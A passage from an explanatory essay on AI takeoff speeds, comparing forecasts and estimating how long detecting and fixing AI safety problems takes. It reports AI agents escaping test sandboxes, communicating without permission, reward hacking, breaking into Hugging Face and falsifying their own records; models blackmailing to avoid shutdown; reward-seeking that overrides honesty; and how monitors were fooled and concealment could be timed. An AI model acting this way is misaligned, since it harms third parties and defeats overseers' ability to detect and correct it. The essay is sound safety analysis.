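For the last link, Davidson points out that some recent progress came from unusually easy improvements, such as those from reinforcement learning. That suggests the same effort produces more progress than he had assumed. The less likely it is that AI caused the speed-up, the more likely this explanation becomes, since something made progress faster. But easy improvements can run out, while a stronger contribution from AI may keep growing.

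### If factories set the pace

A software loop would run inside data centers. Cotra's February 2026 essay, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, compares that possibility with a slower one. Cotra measures speed by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world would make in each calendar year. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics.

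In a fast takeoff, AI improves its own software and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little during that time. Afterwards, AI needs months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.

In a slow takeoff, AI can't keep speeding up its own development through software alone. It must also automate the physical work this depends on, including making chips and the machines that make them. This is slower because robots, mines and factories take time to build and to copy themselves. People would also see physical changes before AI could do all of science. Even so, technology would become unrecognizable within years of science being automated.

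A physical limit would lengthen the window without stopping growth. In the example with b at 0.5, suppose factories allow capability to double at most once a year. The limit takes effect at a capability of about 29, and the window from 50 to 100 then lasts a year instead of eight months. How strict the limit is depends on how much of the progress requires new hardware. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent speed-up at Anthropic. This shows that better software can raise capability to some extent without a matching increase in hardware, but not that it can do so throughout a takeoff.

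Cotra adds that many people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all. They think automated research might speed up progress modestly, or just keep it from slowing as discoveries become harder.

### Research judgment that is hard to check

A skill that AI learns slowly could also limit progress. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research taste into two skills, "transfer" and "validity". Researchers usually try ideas in small experiments and then run the best one at full scale. Transfer is the share of the small-scale gain that remains at full scale. Validity is how well the measured gain corresponds to real value, such as a model's usefulness to people.

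Companies can train AI to improve transfer, because each full-scale run shows whether the small experiment's result held. Training AI to improve validity is harder. A training method might raise a benchmark score by teaching the model to exploit flaws in the benchmark, and the researchers might find out only when customers use the model for real work.

In the AI Futures model, research taste improves by three standard deviations, measured across human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In ronbodkin's baseline, transfer improves at that rate but validity improves by only half a standard deviation, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If validity improves as fast as transfer, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. Slowing validity to one-sixth the rate delays TED-AI by only 20 months because the rest of the research keeps speeding up.

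The figure of half a standard deviation is an assumption, and the forecast depends on it. Some evidence suggests that AI does lag at this kind of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the test has only 92 pairs, covers one field, and measures agreement with people, who may be wrong. A single result also can't show how fast models are improving, which is where the two forecasts differ.

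### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a "normal technology", one that changes the world no faster than people and organizations adopt it. In a September 2026 Substack note, Narayanan applied this view to AI research in response to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research AI had automated. The AI Futures Project extended the same kind of data to late 2027.

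Narayanan argues that people are too quick to infer an intelligence explosion from companies delegating tasks to AI. A company can delegate tasks without fully automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. Even faster progress may not lead to recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement may not lead to an explosion.

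Narayanan points to programming as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship software only moderately faster and still need programmers, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. People had expected software output to explode and programmers to become obsolete. Narayanan expects the same pattern when AI can do almost every research task. He thinks people will hand over whatever they can specify and keep the work in between, which is hard to define but essential. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

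Narayanan also warns that productivity can rise without progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, since researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Even if AI improved itself without people, he expects bottlenecks outside the AI companies to keep it from becoming superintelligent.

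METR's report, published about six weeks later, weakens one part of this argument, because automation seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Narayanan's claim that people can recognize real progress only in hindsight partly answers this, since a rising index may reflect the wrong thing. The programming precedent is also less reassuring than it looks, because a danger could arise inside an AI company before most customers had adopted its latest system. His case is stronger against the later steps, from faster progress to an explosion, for which nobody has direct evidence.

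Another sceptic, the researcher Ege Erdil, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge and that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan.

### Christiano's forecasts in 2018 and 2026

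Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the case for a slow takeoff, now thinks a very fast one is quite possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

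In an earlier interview with Patel, he gave much longer timelines, with a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), he now points to METR's report and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month.

Christiano's picture of takeoff has changed less than his dates. He still expects AI to gradually take over the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world a decade ago, apart from the timing. But the new forecast fits poorly with the slow takeoff he expected in 2018, when he thought world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. At the recent growth rate of 3% a year, output grows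 by only about 13% in four years. If superintelligence came within a year and doubled output in the year after that, there would be no time for the slower doubling first, and the takeoff would be fast by his own test. The takeoff could still count as slow by that test if superintelligence took years to affect the economy, although the danger might have come long before.

Christiano also thinks such a transition is unlikely to look smooth. He doubts that companies and governments are ready to notice when things start to go wrong, so the delay in detecting problems could take up much of the already short time available to respond.

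### Observations that would separate the positions

Several of these forecasts will be testable by the end of 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development:

| Position | What it leads people to expect |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An SAR has probably arrived, and progress is still accelerating |
| ronbodkin's staged model | AI is excellent at experiments with clear results but still weak at judging real value |
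| Erdil | AI can beat any video game on the Steam store and guide robots through simple chores at human speed, but full automation remains far off |
| Narayanan | AI does nearly all definable research tasks, without any sudden change in the pace of progress |

Cotra distinguishes fast from slow takeoff by the order of events, not their dates. Takeoff is fast if AI becomes vastly superhuman while factories and robots still work much as before, and slow if physical production speeds up markedly before AI can do all of science.

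Mowshowitz notes that small differences in acceleration can make large differences in timing, so a missed date would be weaker evidence than it seems. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

The most useful test would be whether algorithmic progress keeps accelerating while compute for experiments stays the same. If each increase in AI labor keeps raising the pace, b is positive and the window will keep shrinking. If the pace levels off while AI labor continues to grow, either compute or the difficulty of new ideas is holding it back. People should also check for gains on work that is hard to score, since ronbodkin and Narayanan both expect benchmarks to overstate progress there. Companies like Anthropic already have much of the data for such a test, but outsiders mostly see the pace of finished models, which combines the effects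 of labor, compute and easy ideas.

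## Whether safety problems show themselves in time

A safety window is useful only if a problem is visible when the window opens and somebody notices it. The first two premises of the case for slow takeoff are that weaker systems show milder forms of stronger systems' problems, and that people who can act on those problems notice them. Two events in 2026 tested these premises. AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers two months after the first signs of trouble, and Anthropic struggled to decide whether it had crossed its own warning threshold.

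### Why small failures might come first

Christiano's 2018 essay is based on the idea that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. Developers try to make AI useful, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, with each system only somewhat better than the last. If failures also become more serious gradually, operators should catch an AI trying to deceive them before there is one that could do so disastrously.

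Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, answered Christiano's essay point by point in a 2021 exchange with him. Yudkowsky accepted that every system has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano's essay had already attributed this gap to the fact that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky replied that a small change to an ape's brain still opened up many skills at once, so AI designers could stumble on a similar change.

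Measured progress has looked more like Christiano's picture so far, because the scores of leading models have risen without enormous leaps. But dangerous behavior could appear suddenly even while average capability rises smoothly.

### An AI that waits until it can hide

Yudkowsky's argument about concealment doesn't depend on a leap in capability. He says that an AI able to hide 95% of what its actions mean will come before one that can hide its actions completely, perhaps by only two hours. In his account, the earlier AI will do nothing suspicious because it doesn't want to get caught.

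A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an AI gains 1 point if a forbidden plan stays hidden and loses 19 points if its operators discover the plan and shut it down. If its chance of staying hidden is p, its expected gain is

p − 19(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 95%. As its ability to hide improves from 50% to 94%, its behavior doesn't change. At 96%, it acts. No milder warning comes first, so the window is zero however slowly capability grows.

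A weaker system might show a sign of a safety problem that people misread. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that partly understands its situation and avoids actions it expects its operators to detect and dislike, so they would probably be pleased with how well it behaved.

This argument assumes the AI judges its chances well and loses little by waiting. An AI that thinks it has a 97% chance of staying hidden when the true figure is 60% will get caught 40% of the time. Developers also run many copies of a model. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1% chance of acting rashly, at least one almost certainly would. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same judgments, so they might all wait.

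METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) gives some evidence on how well current models could hide misbehavior. A researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test the company's monitoring software, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to escape notice. Much of that protection would disappear if models stopped writing out their reasoning or learned to disguise it.

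Tests before release have a related weakness. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that models may recognize when someone is testing them, so misbehavior could go undetected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the isolated computers they ran on. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

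| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, though they should be working alone |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees signs of both kinds of behavior |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload a shared service; staff treat this as a security incident, rebuild the service and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
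| 11–12 July | Agents take control of Hugging Face servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The problem appeared in a milder form first. The first message came 60 days before agents took control of Hugging Face servers, but OpenAI's security alert came 68 days after that message. If the break-in is the harm to prevent, the detection lag was about a week longer than the safety window. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

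OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. The team that saw the odd behavior in late May did not make its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. Those leaders fixed what looked like an ordinary security fault, and the repair happened to delete the agents' message board. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

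The agents were trying to cheat on a test. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI compares it to a game-playing AI from a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Developers had known about reward hacking and worked on it for years, but the early examples gave little idea of what many capable agents would do together.

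#### METR's investigation

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

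Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out the answers by other means but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The scorer did not check for such answers, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

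The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this, which supports the worry that some failures appear only at scale.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. Investigators rely on such records to learn what happened, so agents that falsify them more skillfully could hide the next warning sign. METR's findings are already somewhat uncertain, because the researchers had to use often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and because the data left out a small part of the activity.

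#### Missing safeguards or a last warning

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" and blames both the models' behavior and its own missing safeguards. In later tests, the models were up to 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That suggests better precautions could have prevented much of the damage. But OpenAI found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training, so the underlying tendency was growing. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

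Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, was more alarmed. In the subtitle of her personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

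The attack fits Christiano's expectation better than Yudkowsky's, because a serious but limited failure came before any catastrophe and the agents acted while people could still read their reasoning. However, the agents were trying to pass a test that would soon end, so they had nothing to gain by waiting. Their behavior is therefore little evidence about how an AI with longer-term aims would act, and their attempts to falsify records are an early form of the concealment that worries Yudkowsky. The attack supports the first premise well for crude cheating but much less for patient deception.

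### Four delays in noticing a problem

The detection lag is the time it takes to run a test that picks up the problem, interpret the result, disclose it to people able to act, and convince them that the problem is real. All four delays affected Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July.

The dispute was over whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross an early warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's safety policy sets this threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

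#### Testing

Tests stop registering improvement once models get nearly everything right. In the equation behind Epoch AI's index, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. If the benchmark has a steepness of 1, improving the model by one unit raises that score to 73%. If the model starts five units above the benchmark's difficulty, the same improvement raises its expected score from 99.3% to 99.8%, a difference of less than one question in a test of a hundred.

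Leading benchmarks often stop separating stronger models from weaker ones within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note. In February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy no longer separated them, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's argument at that time rested on a survey of 16 employees. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also stopped separating stronger models from weaker ones, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

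METR thought this survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the survey.

METR's own tests have also reached their limit. METR could estimate only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about eleven months of progress. With a measurement this imprecise, METR could not tell whether a nine-month safety window had just begun or had already ended.

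Safeguards also need testing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse.

#### Interpretation

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. But Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold of two. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

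The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, so more careful arithmetic could not have shown whether the speed-up had reached the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's later documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which could be above or below the threshold.

Measures of progress also lag behind the research. By the time a new model's scores show a faster trend, researchers have done the work that produced it and may be well into the next model. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a filing to investors on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

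#### Disclosure and internal use

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, 30 days after the date it covered. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, but they had to rely entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

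Outsiders are slowest to learn about models that companies use only internally. The August report revealed that Anthropic had built Model 2, a system more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The company did not plan to release it. Rules that require safety tests only before a public release would not cover such a model, or the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

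METR has begun to examine internal use directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report found it plausible that such agents could start a small rogue deployment, running without their developers' permission or control. This was also a general warning from outside OpenAI before July, although it did not predict the attack on Hugging Face.

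#### Agreement

Even people with access to the private evidence disagreed about whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. After looking at evidence from October, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first was about one model and the second was about where the research was heading.

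This declaration came 118 days after 15 July, so it was at least that late if the July models had crossed the threshold. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 index points a year, capability would have risen by more than nine points in that time, enough for the time horizon to double almost twice. In the earlier example, 43% of the nine-month window would have passed before anyone began a repair.

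Agreement can take even longer outside the companies. People who can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment must decide how far to trust those who have seen it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it. Yudkowsky doubts that even an obvious warning brings a proportionate response. He suggests that a smaller attack a year before those of 11 September 2001 would not have received a tenth of the attention.

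### Why testing every six months becomes less adequate

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. If capability reaches a warning level the day after a six-monthly test, nobody will find out for six months. If it is equally likely to reach the level at any time between tests, the average delay is three months.

How much capability rises during that delay depends on the growth curve. Over an interval of τ years, linear growth adds kτ units. Exponential growth adds C · (e^(rτ) − 1) units, which increases with C, the capability at the last test. In the earlier example, one curve gains 5 units a year and the other 50% a year, and the danger level of 100 is 50 units above the warning level. With six-monthly tests:

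| Capability at the last test | Linear gain before the next test | Exponential gain before the next test | Exponential gain as a share of the 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 22% |
| 80 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36% |

The linear gain is always 5% of the distance from warning to danger. The exponential gain starts slightly smaller but is more than seven times as large by the time capability reaches 80. A testing schedule that seems generous in the early years therefore becomes inadequate, even though the percentage growth rate never changes.

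A six-month delay takes up 5% of the ten-year linear window and 29% of the 1.7-year exponential one. If AI speeds up its own development, the delay can take up a larger share of the window. With the feedback strength b at 0.5, it takes up about three-quarters. With b at 1, the window lasts only three months, so it could open and close between two tests.

Anthropic's faster recent progress also means that capabilities would grow more between its six-monthly reports. The time horizon would grow about 2.8-fold between reports at the company's old pace of 15 index points a year, but about 7.5-fold at the recent pace of 29. To keep the growth between reports at 2.8-fold, Anthropic would have to report about every three months.

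Developers could instead schedule tests by capability, running a new set each time a capability index rose by a fixed number of points. Tests would then become more frequent as progress sped up. Developers can monitor some risks continuously. After the July attack, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time, because any one of them may fail. Continuous monitoring removes the wait between tests, but people still need time to interpret the results.

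### Lower thresholds and more false alarms

A company can make up for slow detection by acting at a lower level of capability. On the 50%-a-year curve, lowering the threshold for action by 18%, from 50 to about 41, starts the response six months earlier, which is the longest delay that six-monthly tests can cause.

The disadvantage is more false alarms, because tests are imprecise. Suppose a system at 50 needs action and a system at 40 does not. The test gives readings that are typically off by about a fifth in either direction. (The errors in the logarithm of the reading follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2.)

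| Threshold for action | Chance of missing a system at 50 | Chance of a false alarm for a system at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 13% |
| 45 | 30% | 28% |
| 40 | 13% | 50% |
| 35 | 4% | 75% |

With the threshold at 50, the test misses half of the systems it should catch. Lowering the threshold to 40 cuts the misses to about one in eight, but half of the systems whose true level is 40 then set off a false alarm. A more precise test would reduce both kinds of error, so better measurement would help more than a different threshold.

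Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a company that tests twice a year has about a 10% chance of at least one a year, and a company that tests every month has about a 46% chance. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slower to believe a real one.

A company can tolerate more false alarms if its response to each one is less disruptive. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing one test by mistake disrupts little work, so the threshold for doing so can be low. Halting all development is far more disruptive, and a company that had to do so at a low threshold would have a strong incentive to dispute the result. A low threshold for closer investigation and a higher one for stopping work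 would avoid some of this conflict.

Anthropic's policy in effect lowers the threshold by letting the company act on an acceleration it expects but has not yet observed. Zinner argues that waiting for benchmark results could make a safety decision lag behind the research it is supposed to govern. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic's filing of 10 November did not specify which future models the company meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. If that acceleration never comes, the declaration will have been a false alarm. Under the company's policy, a false alarm would mainly burden Anthropic with closer monitoring of its own research, more security work and additional safety assessments.

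## How long it takes to fix a safety problem

The correction lag, the time from recognizing a safety problem to having a working fix in use, has ranged from two days to more than ten years, depending on the kind of fix. A company can withdraw a faulty model almost immediately if it has a better one to go back to. Researchers may need years to remove the cause of a fault, and governments usually need years to make every developer apply a fix. The case for slow takeoff depends on these fixes being in place before AI reaches the danger level and continuing to work on the stronger systems that follow.

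### Withdrawing a faulty model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its standing instructions to limit the harm |
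| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The detection lag was about three days and the correction lag about two. OpenAI could have avoided both, because some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests showed good results, and the users who tried the update liked it. The sycophancy came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

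Going back to the old version didn't solve the underlying problem, and OpenAI was still testing fixes when it announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Withdrawal has two requirements that a more serious case might not meet. The company must control every copy of the model, which it can't do once the public has downloaded the weights, and it must have an older version without the fault. If the fault goes back several generations, withdrawal means giving up months or years of progress, which a company with close rivals will be reluctant to do.

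### Removing the cause

New training can remove some faults within months. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models acted as agents in fictional companies and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, released that May, did so in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released about five months later in October, has never resorted to blackmail on the same test.

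In a more technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe what worked. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

Reward hacking, the kind of cheating behind the Hugging Face attack, has lasted much longer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues, 2016) described it as an open problem. Ten years later, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related tendency, called reward-seeking, grew stronger during training. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process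 that scores its work.

The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

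| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted would earn a reward. These were research versions, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

Reward-seeking may be hard to remove because it can look the same as good behavior. If a model learns the wrong lesson, developers normally add training examples in which that lesson leads to a bad score. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score as well as an honest one, so training doesn't penalize it.

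Nobody has solved this problem yet, so ten years is only a minimum. It also isn't typical, because a list of problems that have lasted ten years leaves out those that people solved sooner. The blackmail case shows that people can fix some faults in AI behavior much faster. Planning a response is difficult because quick and slow problems to fix can look similar when they first appear.

### Making law

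The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages, according to the law firm Cooley. An amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in education, employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. If that date holds, these duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

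The EU can act faster on a narrower question. The Commission proposed an amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban started on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

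The United States has no comparable federal law. Eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, two Democrats and a Republican outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced models. They were still asking experts for advice on the text when they announced it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

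Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the draft bill's measures would start only 18 months after it passes, which they call the bill's biggest problem. Even if Congress had passed it at the start of December 2026, those measures would not have started until June 2028. But the Commerce Secretary's power to halt dangerous models in an emergency would begin almost at once. The White House can also move faster than Congress. It has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, although auditors help people find problems more than fix them.

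A law can require developers to use a fix only if researchers have found one. If nobody knows how to remove reward-seeking, a law against it can only keep the affected models out of use. If legislators and researchers work at the same time, the correction lag is the longer of their two delays, but if legislators wait for researchers to find a fix, it is the sum of the two.

### Which repairs fit in which window

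These delays can be compared with the growth of AI's time horizon. In the earlier invented example, a problem could cause a catastrophe once AI reaches a 160-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every T months and a repair takes L months, the repair must start before the horizon reaches

160 / 2^(L/T) hours

The next table applies this formula to doubling times of four months and two months. With the earlier conversion from index points to hours, these roughly match Anthropic's progress before and since October 2025, respectively.

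| Correction | Time | Must start before this horizon: doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the old GPT-4o | 2 days | 158 hours | 156 hours |
| Training Claude not to blackmail | 5 months | 67 hours | 28 hours |
| EU ban on intimate images | 12 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, once passed | 18 months | 7 hours | 19 minutes |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 79 months | under 1 second | under 1 second |

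If the problem becomes visible at an 8-hour horizon, the window is 17 months at the slower pace and nine at the faster one. A withdrawal or a five-month retraining fits in both. A law that takes a year fits only at the slower pace. The 18 months in the SAFE AI Act are slightly too long for either window, but would fit in the 28 months implied by METR's average trend since 2019. A law that takes as long as the EU's high-risk duties would fit in none of the three, so legislators would have to begin before anyone saw a warning.

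These figures leave out the time it takes to recognize the problem. At OpenAI, more than two months passed between the first sign of agents' unauthorized communication and the discovery of their attack on Hugging Face. A delay that long plus a five-month repair would take up more than seven months of a nine-month window.

People would have far more time if the danger depended on how widely society uses AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. On that view, even a law that took seven years could arrive in time for harms that spread through hiring, schools or medicine, though it would help less against a danger that arose inside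 an AI company.

### Whether AI can speed up the repairs

The systems that speed up AI research could also speed up safety research. Whether that is enough depends on how much each speeds up. If AI capability grows twice as fast, the safety window is half as long, so a repair that only just fit before must now take half the time. In general, **safety work must speed up at least as much as the growth that shortens the window**, unless the repair had time to spare. For example, if a 12-month repair had a 17-month window and growth became twice as fast, the window would shrink to 8.5 months and the repair would need to be only about 1.4 times as fast.

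AI already does part of this work. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write training material that corrected its own behavior. In their most efficient method, Claude wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, then rewrote its replies to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Training on these conversations reduced misbehavior in the tests to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting. Claude saved people the long task of writing the material by hand, but the researchers still chose the method and judged the results.

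William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI will speed up progress most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and much less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. This is partly good news for AI safety, because safety researchers can run most of their experiments on computers.

But people's thinking, conversations and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key advisory meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice. They also imagine history moving ten times as fast, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took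 part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help people make decisions, perhaps significantly, but not enough to remove these limits.

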